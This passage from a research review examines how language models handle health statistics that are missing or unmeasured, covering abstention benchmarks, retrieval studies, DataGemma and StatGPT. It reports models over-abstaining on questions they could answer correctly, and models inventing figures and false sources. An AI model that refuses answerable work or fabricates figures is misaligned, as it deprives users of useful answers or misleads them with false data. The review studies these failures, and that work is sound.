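| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.4% | 65.9% |

The Llama, Gemma and Phi models rarely abstained, and MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, abstained even less often than the general version. The Qwen models abstained more often, but their abstention rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Qwen3 0.6B abstained more often than the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

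The high abstention rates of Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B mostly reflect a general tendency to abstain, with little sign that the models detected missing data. Qwen2.5 7B, which looks like the most honest model at first sight, abstained on 56% of the questions with nothing removed, and removing the key fact raised this rate by less than 10 percentage points. Qwen3 0.6B's rate hardly changed. Some of Qwen2.5 7B's abstentions on complete questions were sensible, since it got only 46% right when it could not abstain. But when it could abstain, it got only 25% right, so it abstained on many questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

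Human annotators checked 49 of the altered questions and judged that abstaining was appropriate for 38. A clinician could still have answered the other 11, so even a perfect model would not have abstained on every question. The Qwen models in this check abstained on only 5 of the 38, or 13% (95% interval about 6% to 27%). The prompt may have discouraged abstaining, because it stated that one option was correct and included the instruction to "make your best effort".

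Worked examples seemed to help some of the models. With four examples, Qwen3 8B abstained on 6% of the complete questions and 27% of the altered ones. But only the examples for altered questions included some in which abstaining was the right answer, so the model may have copied that pattern.

The paper's results for OpenAI's models are hard to trust. It lists an abstention rate of exactly zero for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions in every condition, even those with no option to abstain, where the other models have no entry. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, some results with and without the key fact are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. These zeros are therefore poor evidence that commercial models never abstain on medical questions.

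A more serious problem is that the comparison of Qwen models with their "thinking mode" on and off mixes the effect of thinking with the effect of worked examples, whatever the models' actual settings were. The accuracy figures for thinking match the average of two other sets of results in the paper, one with worked examples and one without. The figures for no thinking match the results without examples. The comparison also includes Qwen2.5 models, which have no thinking mode. Machcha and colleagues conclude that thinking slightly reduces abstention, in line with AbstentionBench, but their comparison can't confirm this.

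Machcha and colleagues also conclude that offering an option to abstain increases models' uncertainty far more than removing a fact does. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses 30% of the questions to set a threshold so that the options above it should include the correct one at least 90% of the time. The more options pass the threshold, the less certain the model is. But adding an option to abstain also adds an option that can pass. For GPT-4.1-nano, the average number of passing options rose by exactly one, from 5.71 to 6.71, so at least some of the measured uncertainty comes from the longer list.

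### Does general caution carry over to health figures?

If hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience applied directly to questions about prevalences that nobody had measured, Fable would invent figures for about 69 of every 100 and Carbon for about 11. But the rates may differ for these questions. Some wrong answers on AA-Omniscience are presumably facts that the model has partly learned, whereas an unmeasured prevalence has no figure to learn. A question about a missing survey may also be harder to recognise as unanswerable if the model has learned many older figures for the same country.

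Results for the same model vary widely between tests. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had high hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience but rated very few of the made-up bacteria in Münch and colleagues' study. Both models could evidently decline when a name was unfamiliar and the prompt included "NA" as an option.

Patterns by developer are not much more dependable. Qwen models abstained relatively often in AbstentionBench, in Machcha and colleagues' study and in Nguyen and colleagues' study of models' internal workings. But Qwen3-235B failed the largest share of grading criteria in Lu and colleagues' test on case reports. Google's models have a better recent record. They had the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience and in Vohra's test with missing medical images, although the two tests used different generations of Gemini. Neither test included requests for health statistics that don't exist.

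In Avnat and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Opus abstained far more often on questions that asked for numbers than on those that asked for words. A model's general abstention rate, averaged over names, dates, places and numbers, could therefore be a poor guide to how often it abstains on health figures.

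## Which instructions and data connections lower the rate, and what do they cost?

Users can try to reduce invented health statistics by rewording their questions, and developers can try connecting the model to documents or a database. Nobody seems to have measured how well either approach works for health statistics. In the closest experiments, researchers gave mostly small open models text that lacked the answer to a question about general knowledge, drugs or diseases. The results should be a better guide to whether a method raises or lowers the rate of invented health figures than to the size of the change.

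### Permission to abstain

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 factual questions, each with five passages. In one version the passages contained the answer, and in another they were on the right topic but lacked it. In a third, Setiawan replaced the answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, such as a different singer's name.

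The basic instruction was to answer using only the passages. A second instruction also let the model abstain if the passages lacked enough information, and a third added a request to reason step by step about whether the information was sufficient. In the last two setups, the model answered again from memory. If it was confident in that answer, software made it abstain when the two answers differed, or when a separate program found that a passage contradicted the answer from memory.

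| Setup | Answered when passages lack the answer | Answered when one passage is wrong | Answered when passages contain the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Permission to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Permission, with reasoning first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Permission, then comparison of the two answers | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Permission, then check for contradictions | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

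(The first column of percentages averages the results for the six combinations of model and question set.)

When given permission to abstain, the models almost stopped answering questions whose answers were missing from the passages. Most of the drop came from Phi-4-mini on one question set, where its rate fell from 26.7% to 1.0%. The other five combinations of model and question set started at 3.6% or less. The reply format probably helped, because even under the basic instruction every reply had to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain". Ordinary chatbots have no such field, so permission may matter more for them. The cautionary prompt in Omar and colleagues' study also had a larger effect, but models still accepted 44% of the invented medical details.

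Asking the model to reason first helped very little. When Setiawan mixed irrelevant passages with ones that contained the answer, asking for reasoning also raised over-abstention from 8.7% to 11.5% among questions the model was known to be able to answer. Omar et al. and Roig both found that lowering the temperature also made little difference.

Permission was much less effective against a wrong passage. The models still answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Setiawan concludes that such prompts make a model check whether the text is sufficient, but not whether it is correct. That seems right, but the test was difficult. None of the other passages contradicted the planted one, and the models could answer only about 12% of the questions correctly from memory, so a model that repeated the planted error was usually following its instructions as well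 as it could.

With health statistics, the planted passage could be a web page with an outdated prevalence figure. An instruction to abstain won't help much there, because the page does contain a figure. Comparing the page with the model's memory could even do harm. When WHO revises an estimate, the new value will conflict with the one the model learned, so the system would abstain on the figures that have changed. In Setiawan's test, comparing the answers also made the models abstain on half of the questions they had answered correctly when they were only given permission to abstain.

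### Number fields, sources and warnings

No model produced the replies in the following illustration. A user uploads a ministry report with the national prevalence of anaemia and asks what share of women in the northern province had anaemia in 2024.

| Instruction | Possible reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the field "prevalence (%)" with a number. | 34.2 | Invented figure |
| Give the figure and its source. | 34.2% (Ministry of Health, annual report) | Invented figure with a false source |
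| If the report lacks the figure, reply that it is unavailable. | The report has no figure for the northern province. | Abstention |

When a form requires a number, the model has no way to abstain. Nobody seems to have compared answers to the same health questions with and without a required number field, but Avnat and colleagues' results suggest the size of the risk. Claude 3 Opus chose "I do not know" for more than a third of their numeric questions, and without that option it would have had to guess. A safer form makes the number optional and has a separate field for the reason it is missing. The program that imports the form has to keep both fields, or it will lose the kind of admission Claude made in Vohra's test.

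Requiring a source is also untested on missing figures. It seems unlikely to help when models answer from memory, since replies that cited the World Bank in Moayeri and colleagues' study were no more accurate than the rest. A citation does give the reader a page to check, which makes an invented figure easier to catch.

Warnings vary in how precisely they describe what might be missing. One prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) has the model classify each question as answerable or not, and lists grounds for abstaining that include unsolvable problems, false premises, ambiguity and contradictions. That list would cover a question about the made-up "2024 National Haemoglobin Census". It would probably miss the question about the northern province, because that question is clear, has no false premise and looks just like one with a published answer.

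The same paper has a prompt for generating encyclopaedia-style documents of about 100 words that explain why some information is unavailable and what it would take to obtain it. Statistics offices could publish genuine notes of this kind. Search software could then find a page stating, for example, that nobody measured anaemia in the province after 2014.

A developer or user can also set a confidence threshold below which the model should abstain. When Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in the question, the models they tested still guessed too often. Software can instead apply the threshold to a confidence score, and researchers have tested this mainly on models that answer from documents.

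### Documents that are relevant but insufficient

Retrieval software usually picks the passages most similar to the question. Similarity depends on the topic, so a page about anaemia in the right country ranks highly even if it lacks the 2024 figure. The model then receives a text that looks like the source of an answer but doesn't contain the figure.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context (the text supplied with a question) as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it. The answer need not be correct, so a page with an outdated or misprinted prevalence still counts as sufficient. Because the definition doesn't rely on knowing the right answer, software can apply it while a system is in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, labelled 93% of 115 difficult examples the same way as people did. In one set of questions that require combining several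 facts, 55.4% came with insufficient context.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that giving a model any text makes it more confident. These percentages are weak evidence for that, because many of the documents contained the answer, in which case a model should abstain less. Gemini's 100% abstention rate without documents also looks more like a reaction to the missing documents than a judgement about each question.

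The questions with insufficient text provide better evidence. The models often answered them wrongly instead of abstaining, but they also got 35% to 62% of them right, partly by recalling training data and partly by filling gaps or guessing correctly. A rule that blocked every answer based on insufficient text would lose these correct answers. The loss would be smaller for health statistics that nobody has measured, since training data cannot contain the measured figures. But if a figure is merely missing from an uploaded report, the model may have learned it in training, and the user then needs to know that it came from somewhere else.

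To avoid a blanket rule, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether each was correct. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A simple statistical model then predicted the risk of error from the label and the confidence, and the system declined to answer when that risk exceeded a chosen level.

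Adding the label raised accuracy among answered questions by up to about 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain was for Gemma 27B on a Wikipedia-based question set, at settings where the system answered few questions. On the set with several facts per question, the label did not raise Gemma's accuracy. A developer can choose the threshold to suit the use, accepting more blanks in a table of death rates than in a quiz.

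The researchers also trained an open model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. Training can increase the number of correct answers, but the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. With Mistral, training that increased abstention also reduced the number of correct answers.

### A figure for the whole country

When a health statistic is missing, a search will often find text with a broader figure, such as a national prevalence when the question is about a province. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, studied a similar mismatch with disease names instead of numbers. They asked models which disease a drug treats, or which one rules out its use, and supplied text that named the exact disease, only its broader disease family, or neither. For example, lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia, but a page might mention only hyperlipidemia.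 The models could choose one of five diseases or "Not enough information to tell".

| Model | Abstained: exact disease named | Abstained: only the family named | Abstained: neither named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 55.3% | 83.8% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5% | 18.1% | 45.0% |

When a page named only the disease's family, 45% to 59% of the answers the models gave were correct, compared with 84% to 95% when it named the disease itself. The three groups contained different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited the pages for 130 questions. In one version they replaced the disease with its family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. On average, the three models declined to answer about 31% of the time with the first version and 48% with the second. Neither version contained the answer, so the 17-point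 difference comes from text that is true and relevant but too general.

This result refines *Sufficient Context* by showing that a document without the answer does not always make a model less cautious. The effect depends on how close the document comes to answering. Compared with no page, pages that named neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, and pages that named only the family raised it by 14.7. The difference was clear in OLMo 2 and Granite but almost absent in Qwen2.5 7B once the researchers allowed for how often it abstained without a page.

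They then told the models to choose "Not enough information to tell" when a page named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 14.0 points on pages that named neither a category nor a disease, and by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. The instruction made the models more cautious on all three kinds of page, with little sign that they recognised when a page named only a broad category.

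A confidence threshold would not have reliably filtered out the wrong answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters assigned their wrong guesses an average probability of 77% to 99%, depending on the model. On pages that named only the family, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 59% to 72% of random pairs, where chance is 50%. A model with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate on these pages than its 7-billion version.

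Multiple choice may exaggerate the problem, because a model can't give a broader answer. In a small test without options, no model named the exact disease from a page that gave only the family, but 17.5% to 45% of the replies named the family. The equivalent for anaemia is giving the national prevalence in reply to a question about a province. This is probably the most useful reply available if it states that the figure is national, but presenting the figure as the province's applies a real number to the wrong population.

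A model sometimes needs to answer one part of a question and abstain on another, as when a user asks for anaemia figures for 2014 and 2024 but only the 2014 survey exists. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of such partly covered questions, reports that its result for an instruction to stay with the supplied text is in line with Setiawan's. For a table of health statistics, partial coverage implies deciding whether to abstain on each cell separately, since a single decision for the whole reply would either omit the 2014 figure or include an invented one for 2024.

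### DataGemma and the missing database entry

Web pages are an unreliable source of statistics even when the figures exist. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a British trial that asked chatbots and search tools for the quarterly change in the UK's gross domestic product (GDP) in 1973. According to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, most gave a wrong answer or refused to answer. One was right at the first attempt and another at the second. Jaan Nellis, who co-wrote the report, mainly blames searches that picked old pages with superseded figures. One question about GDP cannot give an error rate for health data, but health estimates also change between editions.

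*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two Google systems, released as DataGemma, that connect language models to a database instead of web pages. The database, Data Commons, is Google's open collection of public statistics, with more than 250 billion data points from bodies such as the United Nations, WHO and CDC.

The first system checks numbers after the model has written them. The researchers trained a Gemma model on about 400 examples to put a plain-language query beside every statistic, so "34.2%" might come with a query for the prevalence of anaemia among women in a particular country. Software breaks the query into a variable, a place and features such as a ranking or a change over time. It then matches the variable and place to codes in the database and fetches the stored value. The user sees the model's number, the stored value and the source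 of that value.

The researchers ran two sizes of the model on 101 test queries, of which 96 concerned statistics.

| Among figures for which the database returned a value | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Figures compared | 366 | 114 |
| Model's own number correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Database's number correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

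The improvement from 5–17% to about 58% applies only where the database returned something. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that only 23% to 24% of the model's queries got a response. (The 366 figures came from 793 queries, which would be a 46% response rate unless some queries returned several figures.) The system adds the database's number to the model's own, so when nothing comes back, as with a missing health statistic, the model's number presumably stays in the reply unchecked. The model's own numbers were rarely right even where a value existed.

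The software that interprets database queries returned the wrong value for 21% to 27% of the figures compared, often a related statistic because the database lacked the right one. These errors are harder to notice than invented figures because the numbers are official statistics with a genuine source.

The second DataGemma system fetches tables before any model writes the reply. A trained Gemma model turns the user's request into simple questions, each asking for one measure in one place. Software retrieves the matching tables and passes them to Gemini 1.5 Pro with the original request. The input averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000 in one case, because tables comparing all countries over many years are long.

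With tables, Gemini made 190 to 210 statistical claims, depending on the size of the Gemma model, and about 99% of them matched the tables. Without tables, it made 28, of which 39% were accurate. The tables therefore reduced the number of wrong figures from about 17 to two or three, despite the higher total. The check compared claims with the tables, so a number copied correctly from the wrong table still passed. Of the conclusions Gemini drew from the numbers, 24% to 28% were wrong or unsupported.

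The main drawback was low coverage, because the replies used figures from the database for only 24% to 29% of the queries. For about four in ten of the remaining queries, the database lacked relevant data, and for another three or four in ten, the Gemma model had generated incomplete or wrong questions. Replying without the database's figures is safe if Gemini then gives no numbers. When the researchers ran Gemini without tables, it mostly gave none, making statistical claims on 9% of the queries.

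Coverage would be worse for the statistics most likely to be missing. Data Commons had more than 100,000 variables for US counties, but far fewer for other rich countries and fewer still elsewhere. It had little data on states and districts outside the United States. The test was also small, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their own team members did most of the evaluation.

### A query in place of a number

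DataGemma required specially trained models, but statistics offices increasingly offer connections that general chatbots can use without special training. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's statistics office launched one that covers more than 2,800 official tables from 70 public bodies, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *统计局推SingStat MCP 助AI聊天机器人直接调取官方统计数据*. ChatGPT or Claude can use it to search for a table, read its description and fetch the data. It only helps users who have installed it. Business Standard's *India eyes AI-powered official stats architecture for seamless data access* lists Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and Finland among the other countries that combine language models with official databases.

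The IMF's StatGPT works on the same principle. Its language model translates a request into a structured query, and the official database supplies the number. The queries follow SDMX, an international standard for describing and exchanging statistics. Unlike the first DataGemma system, which had the model write a number and then looked for a better one, StatGPT doesn't require the model to write a number. Tebrake and colleagues claim that users get the exact published figure "every time".

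If the database has no value, the query should return nothing. An invented figure could then appear only if the model that words the reply generated one from its training data despite the empty result. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often that happens in StatGPT, or an independent test of its overall accuracy. An empty result may mean that nobody measured the figure, that this database does not hold it, or that the query was wrong. A careful reply would therefore say which database was searched and for what, without concluding that no figure exists.

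StatGPT's coverage of health is probably thin. The software company EPAM builds it with the IMF, and EPAM's *Market Research Society report* names the IMF, the World Bank, Eurostat and national statistics offices as sources. The World Bank's main database holds some health data. An announcement from eTrade for all lists tuberculosis incidence, undernourishment and an index of health coverage among the database's December 2025 updates, so StatGPT might find a country's tuberculosis rate if it has access to that database. But BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility* does not list WHO among the supporters of SDMX. When Research Live covered the British trial, StatGPT worked with country-level data, so it would not have had the data to answer a question about a northern province.

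Retrieving an exact number does not help if the query specifies the wrong one. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides for the IMF, shows that a plain request for growth and inflation in the G7 countries could refer to any of 20 data providers and a long list of indicators, including two price indices for GDP alone. Health requests are just as ambiguous. "Anaemia in women" might or might not be limited to pregnant women, and "the latest figure" might be an old survey or a newer modelled estimate.

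Rayeed and colleagues measured how hard it can be for a model to choose the right query. They had software list the members of a disease family in a medical catalogue. When the software was given the right family, the list contained the target disease 98.5% of the time. When Qwen2.5 7B had to pick the family from a drug's Wikipedia page, this fell to 30.0%. The catalogue was of little use without the right query, although this was a small model with a messy page, and newer models would surely do better.

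As a stopgap for people without such a tool, Tebrake and colleagues suggest using several prompts to narrow the request to one dataset and then to one series. For anaemia, a user could first choose WHO's estimates, then women aged 15 to 49, then the country and year. If a series does not exist, the user may find out before asking for its value. This takes longer than asking a single question, so some users may prefer to open WHO's table themselves.

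### Correct answers lost

Setiawan's results allow a rough estimate of when permission to abstain is worth its cost. Where the passages contained the answer, 378 of 3,000 replies changed from an answer to an abstention. Of those answers, 205 had been wrong and 173 correct. If a correct answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs *L* points, permission pays on these questions when

$$205L > 173$$

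which means when *L* is above about 0.84. If half of all questions had no answer in the passages, the inventions avoided there would lower the threshold to about 0.46. A wrong death rate in a vaccination plan surely does more harm than that. The estimate is a little generous to permission, because Setiawan counted only exact matches as correct, so some of the 205 wrong answers may have been right in other words.

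Even without such an instruction, models also differ in how often they decline to answer when they have enough information. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of answering from supplied evidence in Japanese and English, a large Qwen3 reasoning model did this on 12% of questions. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to do so more often, as did Claude, in line with an earlier study. The same cautionary prompt could therefore help a model that guesses too often but make an already cautious one nearly useless for filling in a table.

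User preferences may also work against abstention. Raters independent of DataGemma preferred the first system's replies to the ordinary model's in 62% of cases for the smaller version and 76% for the larger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that people like replies with statistics, and training had made the models write more of them. They also think the training made the smaller model more prone to hallucination. If they are right, users may rate a model lower for leaving out a number that nobody has measured, and training on those ratings would push the model back towards inventing one.
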